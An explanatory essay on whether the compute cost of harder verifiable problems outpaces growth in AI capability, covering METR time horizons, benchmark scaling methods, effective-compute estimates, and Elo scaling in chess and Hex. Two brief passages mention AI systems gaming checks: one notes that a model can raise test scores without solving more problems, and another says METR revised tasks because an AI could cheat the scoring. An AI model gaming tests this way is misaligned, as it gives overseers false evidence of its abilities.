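# Difficulty Scaling in Verifiable Tasks: Does the Cost of Harder Problems Outgrow AI Capability?

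## What difficulty, capability and cost mean here

In mathematics, programming and board games, people can recognise a correct answer far more easily than they can find one. AI systems have progressed quickly in all three fields, from beginners' exercises to problems that specialists had failed to solve, and each advance has required spending on chips, electricity and researchers. Anyone forecasting further progress has to ask how much a developer must spend to move an AI from one level of difficulty to the next, and whether that cost grows faster than the means to pay it.

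How fast cost rises with difficulty depends on the method as well as on the problem. Trying every combination of a four-digit lock takes up to 10,000 attempts, and a five-digit lock takes up to 100,000. Each extra digit multiplies the maximum number of attempts by ten, while checking any one combination still takes a few seconds. But a thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most ten attempts per digit, so 40 for the four-digit lock and 50 for the five-digit lock.

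### Verifiable tasks

A verifiable task is one whose answer can be checked reliably and with far less work than it takes to find. Checking can be easier because a solver may have to search through a huge number of candidates, while a checker looks at only one, as in Sudoku. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but a layperson little time to try out. Not all tasks are easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests. The language Lean does this for whole mathematical proofs, because a computer checks every step once a person or an AI has written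 the proof in Lean.

Easy checking matters to AI because a developer can let a model make millions of attempts and train it on those that pass. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. As evidence, Wei cites benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei grants, a test that is hard to check is unlikely to become a popular benchmark. The law also doesn't account for how much computing a task requires, since "possible to solve" covers both a problem that takes an hour of computing and one that takes more computing than the world can supply.

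The word "reliably" also needs qualifying. Programmers commonly check code by running tests, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a failed test is good evidence that a program is wrong, while a pass rules out only the faults the tests check for. An AI can therefore raise its test score without solving more problems. Lean is much stricter, but it checks only the theorem as written, which may differ from the one its author intended.

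### What a developer pays for

Difficulty means how hard a problem is on a stated scale, such as the time a skilled person needs to solve it or the share of AI models that solve it. Capability is the difficulty at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time, within a stated budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. The same model has a shorter horizon if the required success rate is 80%, and often a longer one if the budget allows more attempts. A cost curve shows how much compute, money or research effort a problem takes at each level of difficulty.

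A developer can pay for success on harder problems in three ways. It can use more computing on each problem by letting the model reason for longer or try more often, train the model more, or pay researchers to find better methods. In the lock example, these correspond to making more attempts, practicing on other locks, and learning to feel the clicks. The developer pays for extra computing again with every new problem, but it pays for training once and spreads the cost over everything the model later does. A better method lowers the cost of all later work, and often competitors' costs as well.

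More chips and better algorithms both make a given level of performance easier to reach, so forecasters combine them into one quantity called effective compute. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm matches the old one's performance with a third of the computing power, a developer that adopts it and keeps the same chips triples its effective compute.

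Estimates of how fast this quantity grows differ mainly in their figures for software. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two central figures gives growth of about fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same fivefold growth in compute but estimates algorithmic gains at two- to sixfold a year, for a total of ten- to thirtyfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold after including the AI company Anthropic's informal estimate of improvements made after the main phase of training.

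Multiplying the two rates assumes that progress in chips and progress in methods are independent, which is not quite true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much less compute one training method needs to match another, and allows that figure to vary with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Some of the measured progress in methods therefore depends on progress in chips. How much is uncertain, because the estimate for large training runs is extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

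### A minimal model

Suppose that each step up in difficulty multiplies the effective compute required by a factor f, and that the effective compute available grows by a factor G each year. A problem n steps above today's level then needs fⁿ times today's effective compute, and after t years the developer has Gᵗ times today's. The system reaches level n when Gᵗ = fⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

n = t × (log G / log f),

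so the system climbs log G / log f steps a year.

If each step costs ten times the last, the system climbs one step a year with G at 10 and 1.7 steps a year with G at 50. If each step costs a thousand times the last, the system still gains a step about every 21 months with G at 50. When resources also grow exponentially, exponentially rising costs do not by themselves stop progress, and the system climbs the scale at a steady rate. Because that rate depends on the logarithm of G, the fivefold difference between the two estimates of G changes the predicted speed by only a factor of 1.7.

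A fall in G would slow progress, and growth in spending is the part of G most likely to falter. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together account for the fivefold growth in compute. If budgets stopped growing while chips and software improved as before, G would drop from about 50 to about 15, and a system facing tenfold steps would slow from 1.7 steps a year to 1.2. The slowdown would probably be larger in practice, because some software gains depend on bigger training runs.

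The model can also be used to estimate f from observed progress. On METR's software and research tasks, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every four to seven months, or between 1.7 and 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this trend to measure growth in capability. If one step is a doubling of task length and G is 50, each step has multiplied the required effective compute by between roughly 4 and 10. Using Epoch AI's whole interval for software progress widens this range to between 2 and 25. The estimate is rough, and it attributes all the gain to training, although some came from letting models reason for longer on each problem.

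### When the steps are not equal

The value of f may not stay constant. It may rise, so that each step multiplies the cost by more than the last one did. The cost curve may contain a cliff, a narrow range of difficulty over which success goes from likely to nearly impossible. In the model, a cliff is a single enormous step. Or there may be a ceiling, a level of performance that more spending of one kind cannot exceed. For example, extra attempts per problem can stop helping while extra training still does.

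With G at 10, the number of complete steps climbed would run as follows.

| Cost of each step | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always 10 times the last | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Rising: 10 times, then 20, then 40, and so on | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Cliff: the fourth step costs a million times, the others 10 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Ceiling at level 4, with steps of 10 times below it | 4 | 4 | 4 |

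After five years, the system that will never improve again is ahead of two systems that will improve further. The rising-cost and cliff cases have the same totals at five and ten years, then diverge widely. A record of levels reached is therefore poor evidence about future progress, unless the forecaster also knows the cost of each step and how sharply success drops just beyond the system's present reach. A system can also get past a cliff of finite height. The million-fold step takes six years at G = 10 and three and a half years at G = 50.

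A theoretical result in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates verifiable tasks from others by their reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the share is 100%, provided that all programs that do the same job count as the same answer. A medical diagnosis may lack facts that further tests would supply, and creative writing has no fixed right answer, so no amount of scale removes that uncertainty. The theorem covers how far the input determines the answer, but not the cost of finding it. For example, the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but computing it is far beyond any budget.

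### Two expectations about returns

The oldest dispute in this area is over which kind of curve describes intelligence itself. François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, expects steeply diminishing returns. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) proposed a model close to the one above, in which every major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. Exponentially growing resources would then yield linear progress, and an AI improving itself on fixed hardware would slow almost to a standstill. Chollet supports this with a small simulation in which researchers take turns picking the best remaining discoveries from a finite pool. The first earns 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet reads this as exponential decline, but that would require a constant ratio between neighbours, and here the ratio shrinks from 2.6 to 1.3.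 Chollet also concedes having no data. A 2017 essay by Chollet added that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks elsewhere, and that their progress tends to be linear or S-shaped. Others who expect returns to fall off early argue that intelligence served humans so well that natural selection should have raised it until more stopped helping. The usual reply is that selection was limited by calories and the width of the birth canal, which do not limit a data centre.

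On the opposite side, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Thorstad reports that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse the broader idea of such a break in history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about whether each gain an AI makes in improving itself leads to more or less than one further gain of the same size. The historical evidence was mixed. Exponentially more computing produced only linear gains in how far ahead chess programs could search, yet the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the stage before it. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of returns covers all cases, but expected returns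 to stay high well past the human level. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky cited the long exponential growth of the world economy against the argument from bottlenecks. The reply also cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human skill at the board game Go after three days of playing itself. That is strong evidence that progress does not naturally stop at the human level in a game with a perfect checker, but weaker evidence about work that is harder to score.

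The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest. Chollet's model allows steady progress as long as resources grow exponentially, so much of the disagreement is about whether AI can raise G through its own research. Tadepalli found such research to be self-sustaining in 49% of simulations.

As of December 2026, AI capability is still rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Frontier scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in mid-September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. AI systems now carry out long programming and research tasks, and during 2026 they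 solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

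## Measuring how difficult a problem is

To plot how cost rises with difficulty, forecasters need a way to measure difficulty. They usually time skilled people on a problem, infer its difficulty from which AI models solve it, or ask experts to rate it. Within one family of problems, they can also use size, since a 400-digit number is usually harder to factor than a 200-digit one. But size can't be used to compare different families, because there is no set way to convert digits to factor into lines of code to write.

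The time people take to solve a problem is measured in familiar units and does not depend on the AI under test. However, it is expensive to collect, and it is a good guide only if AI fails most on the problems that take people longest. Solve rates don't require that assumption because they measure difficulty for AI directly, often from results that developers already publish. But they cannot rank problems against one another if every model solves them or none does.

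Expert ratings can cover problems that nobody has solved, such as open conjectures in mathematics. However, they rank problems without measuring how much harder one is than another. A problem rated 8 is judged harder than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as hard. Experts also judge by the methods they know, so an unexpected idea can suddenly make a rating wrong. The human-time scale sometimes relies on expert judgment too, because researchers who cannot afford to time people on a week-long task ask an expert to estimate how long it would take.

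### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on human time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The AI attempts each task several times.

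To turn the results into one number, METR fits a logistic curve. If p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p). The number α is higher for a more capable AI, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

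Suppose an AI solves 90% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a fall by a factor of 36. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling divides the odds by the fourth root of 36, or about 2.45. The odds reach 1 to 1, or 50% success, after about 2.45 doublings (the matching number is a coincidence), which puts the 50% time horizon at about 82 minutes. The odds are 4 to 1, or 80% success, at about 28 minutes. METR's actual calculation uses the same principle but fits the curve to all the tasks at once.

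Tasks that take people the same time differ a good deal in how hard they are for AI, so an AI with a 50% horizon does not have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the AI and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%.

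In METR's first study, horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as at 50%. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, which has two adjustable parameters, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that an AI that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

### Inferring difficulty from solve rates

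Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them at the same time. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 50% on a hard test and 90% on an easy one, so its odds of a correct answer are 1 and 9. Model B scores 80% on the hard test, so its odds there are 4, four times A's. The Rasch model assumes that this ratio is the same on every test, so it predicts that B's odds on the easy test are 36, or a score of 97%. If model C has taken only the easy test and scored 75%, its odds are a third of A's, and its predicted score on the hard test is 25%. This puts models that have taken different tests on one scale, as long as other models link the tests, as A does here by taking both. If B actually scored 85% on the easy test, the prediction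 would be wrong, which would suggest that a single number cannot describe what these models are good at.

METR uses a closely related formula that replaces each task's estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. This assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which extends the Rasch model to whole benchmarks. Each AI model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty. Two models released years apart may have no informative test in common, because the older one fails everything on the new tests and the newer one gets nearly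 everything right on the old ones. Models released in between have middling scores on both, which makes it possible to place the older and newer models on the same scale.

The index can therefore follow progress over a much wider range than any one benchmark, but its unit has no meaning outside the index. An employer can't tell from an index score of 166 what the AI can do, whereas a time horizon of four hours gives at least some idea. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb for converting index points to time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five index points. If the rule still holds, the recent rise of 14 points a year means that the horizon is doubling about every four months.

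### METR's series

In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had reached around 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR replaced the tasks with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an AI could cheat the scoring. The table gives METR's comparison of the two versions, with confidence intervals in brackets.

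| | March 2025 version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

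The new version's figure for the whole period relies on old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. Measured progress since 2023 is faster in the new version, although the AI models had not changed, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes these changes mostly to the choice of tasks. The intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap, so the data are compatible with no change in the trend. Still, citing 131 days as a property of AI leaves out that a different reasonable set of tasks gave 165 days.

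METR published further estimates on this version until May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It made its next large revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The revised suite has tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

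### The same progress on different scales

Suppose an AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every year, and each doubling of a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 1. The same five years of progress can then look very different.

| Year | Time horizon | Doublings so far | One-hour tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 1 | 27% |
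| 2 | 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 8 hours | 5 | 95% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, since the first year adds a quarter of an hour and the last adds four hours. It is steady when measured in doublings, and when measured by the share of one-hour tasks solved, it speeds up and then slows almost to nothing. All three scales rank the AI's yearly versions in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. A forecaster can turn any steady rise into an acceleration or a slowdown by stretching some parts of a scale and squeezing others, without changing the ranking.

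Claims about cost have the same problem. If every doubling of the horizon takes four times the effective compute, then each doubling takes the same multiple of compute. But each additional hour takes a smaller multiple than the last: 4 times the compute to go from one hour to two, 2.25 times from two to three, and about 1.8 times from three to four. Measured by the share of one-hour tasks solved, a fourfold increase in compute adds 23 percentage points at one stage and only seven later, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. All three descriptions fit the same compute use, so whether each step takes a larger multiple of compute than the last depends on how a step is defined.

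The assumption that each doubling of human time adds equal difficulty fails in practice on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, keeping human time as the measure but letting the data determine how difficulty changes with it. They found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

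Nguyen and Fithian checked that they had not just fitted noise by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them from the rest. Their estimates did better than the usual method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

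The steady growth in METR's chart survives this finding when ability is measured from success and failure alone. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each AI's ability this way, without converting it back into human time, and once rescaled, these abilities almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR had in effect measured ability rather than time by forcing a straight line through the flat stretch, so readers should be careful about taking the minutes literally. The straight relation also may not continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks. An unusually flat stretch after that would make horizons jump sharply, and an unusually steep one would make them stall while ability rose as before.

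A change of scale can also alter an estimated growth rate. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. It measured each question's difficulty by the time a person needs to answer it, and separately by the length of the shortest written reasoning with which o3-mini had solved it. The difficulty that models could handle doubled every 373 days in human time (interval 167 to 691) and every 437 days in reasoning length (interval 341 to 571), so the two scales roughly agree. Agreement between such different scales is better evidence of steady exponential growth than a good fit on either one.

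The cost of solving a particular problem and the date when an AI first solved it do not depend on the difficulty scale. A sudden break in a trend is also fairly robust to the choice of scale, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. The post *METR Time Horizons* claims there was such a break, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes cannot explain this change, because METR's figures closely follow the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian calculated. But a gradual bend can come from the scale, and it is hard to tell one from a sudden break with only a handful of leading models a year and wide intervals around each.

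The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. In March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In a later analysis of Time Horizon 1.1, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Tasks that are hard only for people

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator almost no time. If a test contained many such tasks, the calculator would appear to have a long time horizon, but that would not predict its performance on other work. It is just as common for a task to be easy for people and difficult for AI.

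METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports large differences between domains. In mid-2025, horizons in competition mathematics, programming and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but the correlation between human time and AI success on video questions was so weak that METR doubted whether a horizon was meaningful there. A person has to watch the whole hour of video to answer even an easy question about it.

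Human time is therefore a good scale of difficulty only where AI success clearly falls as human time rises, and a forecaster can check this before using it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time. For METR's software tasks, the relation is clear overall but not among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Even where the relation is clear, the resulting time horizon depends on the test used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons, but the horizons depended on whose solving times were used and on the mix of puzzles.

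### Errors in the human times

METR lacks usable measurements for 29% of its tasks and relies on expert estimates instead. This is true of 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the part of the scale that matters most for the newest models is based mainly on expert judgment. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative sample.

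The effect of such errors depends on whether they are the same throughout the scale. If every estimate is twice the true time, all horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found roughly this pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. Horizons also rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages times.

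The doubling time is reasonably safe against random mistakes and a constant bias, but a bias that changes with task length would look like a change in the speed of progress. For example, if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the measurements would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without data that METR has not released. Experts might also misjudge long projects by a larger factor than short ones.

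### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test needs tasks both shorter and longer than an AI's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, to locate that horizon. Once the AI solves almost everything in the test, the estimate depends on an assumption about longer tasks that the test doesn't include. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the AI solves 85% of them. If each further doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 2.5, the 50% horizon is about 60 hours. If each doubling divides them by 1.8, the horizon is about 124 hours. Both slopes are plausible, and the test can't show which is right without tasks longer than 16 hours.

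METR reached this situation in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was too wide to show whether progress had accelerated, even though the point estimate was twice that of the best model two months earlier. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the top of a test's range. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of older models changed little, but those of recent models fell by up to 20%.

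A saturated test can make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. Percentage scores level off near 100% even while AI keeps improving, and time horizon estimates can rise sharply because of results on a few tasks. Adding harder tasks is the obvious remedy, but Time Horizon 1.1 showed that a new set of tasks can change the measured trend. Retesting older models on the new tasks helps distinguish progress in AI from differences between the tests.

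### Clean tests and real work

The tasks in these tests are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Real projects often involve vague goals, other people, scarce resources and mistakes that cannot be undone. In its first study, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. It later reported that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring alone.

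Naam uses data that AI companies have released about their staff's use of AI to argue that the gap is large enough to make forecasts based on time horizons badly misleading. By Naam's calculation, AI agents complete 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did.

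OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which implies that the task length they could handle more than doubled in seven months, regardless of which curve is fitted to the data.

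Fitting METR's formula to these percentages suggests that much of the disagreement comes from measuring at different success rates. If each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, which is within the range METR has found on its tests. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is close to Naam's figure and hardly any growth. Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so the agents gained far more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those used to fit them, but they suggest that Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth can both be correct for the same agents.

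The human times are also not directly comparable. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher's 16 minutes could therefore correspond to more than two hours on METR's scale. That would explain most of the 33-fold gap but leave a factor of at least three.

Changes in what people ask of AI also complicate the comparison. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The success rates understate progress if researchers kept giving the agents easy work and added harder work, but overstate it if researchers stopped making requests they had learned would fail.

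Naam's criticism applies most strongly to anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job that an employer can hand over to an AI. It applies less to work that resembles the test, including much of mathematics and programming, because those problems already come with a precise statement and an automatic check. But even inside OpenAI, success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

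## Board games as a test case with a known limit

Board games avoid most of these measurement problems. Their rules never change, programs can play each other thousands of times, and researchers can count how much computing each program uses. Computers have also worked out perfect play in some small games, so researchers can tell how far a program falls short of it. Games therefore let researchers measure how much computing each level of skill requires, across nearly the whole range from random moves to perfect play.

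### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each expect 50% of the points in a game. A 200-point rating lead raises the stronger player's expected share to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. The formula for this expected share has the same form as item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) reports that most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and that only a handful of people at any time are above 2800. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating from one pool of players is hard to compare with one from another.

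Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds (their expected score divided by the opponent's) by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds.

### What each doubling of computing bought

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. Each turn by one player is called a ply. Belle, a Bell Labs chess computer, searched eight plies deep in 1978 and in 1983 became the first machine to earn the title of master, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. Its co-creator Ken Thompson played matches between copies of Belle that differed only in search depth. In twenty-game matches, the three-ply copy scored 4 points against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5.5 against the five-ply copy. These results imply gaps of about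 240 and 170 rating points, though twenty games are too few to measure a gap to within 100 points.

Searching one ply deeper took Belle about 5.5 times as much work. A rule of thumb at the time was that doubling a program's speed added 100 rating points, which would make an extra ply worth about 250. In a longer series of matches, with searches up to nine plies deep, Ken Thompson found that the gains were smaller than this rule predicted once ratings passed 2000.

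*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the longest record, with ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. The table converts these and other figures into points per doubling of computing power. The figures for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, come from *Useful data*, a page of its test results.

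| Program or record | Points per doubling of computing |
|---|---|
| Belle, rule of thumb | 100 |
| Deep Blue, its designers' planning estimate | 60 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 74 |
| An older Stockfish, going from one minute a game to eight | 73 |
| Stockfish 14, going from four minutes a game to eight | 12 or 42, depending on the openings |

Most of these figures are surprisingly close, given that they span sixty years and two very different games. Much of the apparent sharp drop in returns in the last figure comes from the way Elo treats draws, as explained below.

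The historical figures probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so a fit to the historical record can't easily separate their effects. The effects are easier to separate in matches where every version of Stockfish gets the same thinking time. In those matches, version 15 (2022) scored 430 to 510 points higher than version 9 (2018), depending on the opening positions. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the same gain would have required 60 to 130 times as much.

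Better algorithms also slow the growth in computation as a search goes deeper. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply in its deepest searches, because it discards unpromising moves early. The comparison with Belle's 5.5 is loose, since Belle examined every move and a ply of Stockfish's search is much less thorough.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains in chess require exponential growth in computing power. This holds when gains are measured in rating points, which are logarithms of a program's odds against an opponent. Ten times the computing power multiplies those odds by about four if the opponent stays fixed. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same kind of relation as a power law in playing strength. Whether fourfold better odds for ten times the computing power count as steeply diminishing returns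 depends on what the added strength is worth to whoever pays for it.

### Jones's Hex experiment

Researchers can use Hex to measure how the compute required grows with the difficulty of the game, because its board can be any size, whereas chess has only one standard board. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used board size as the measure of difficulty and trained about 200 small neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

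Jones trained the networks with AlphaZero, which starts from random play and uses no human games. The network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead to improve on them. Training teaches the network to predict the improved moves and the winner. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other in about 700 million games. The best agents also matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set perfect play at a rating of zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

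For each board, Jones took the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of training. Between random play and perfect play, the results followed a simple formula:

Elo = 510 log₁₀ C − 430 n − 4400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the number of rows. Ten times the training adds about 510 points. An extra row costs 430 points, and making up for it takes 430/510 of a tenfold increase, which is a factor of 7. On a 9×9 board, a single graphics card reached near-perfect play in a little under three hours.

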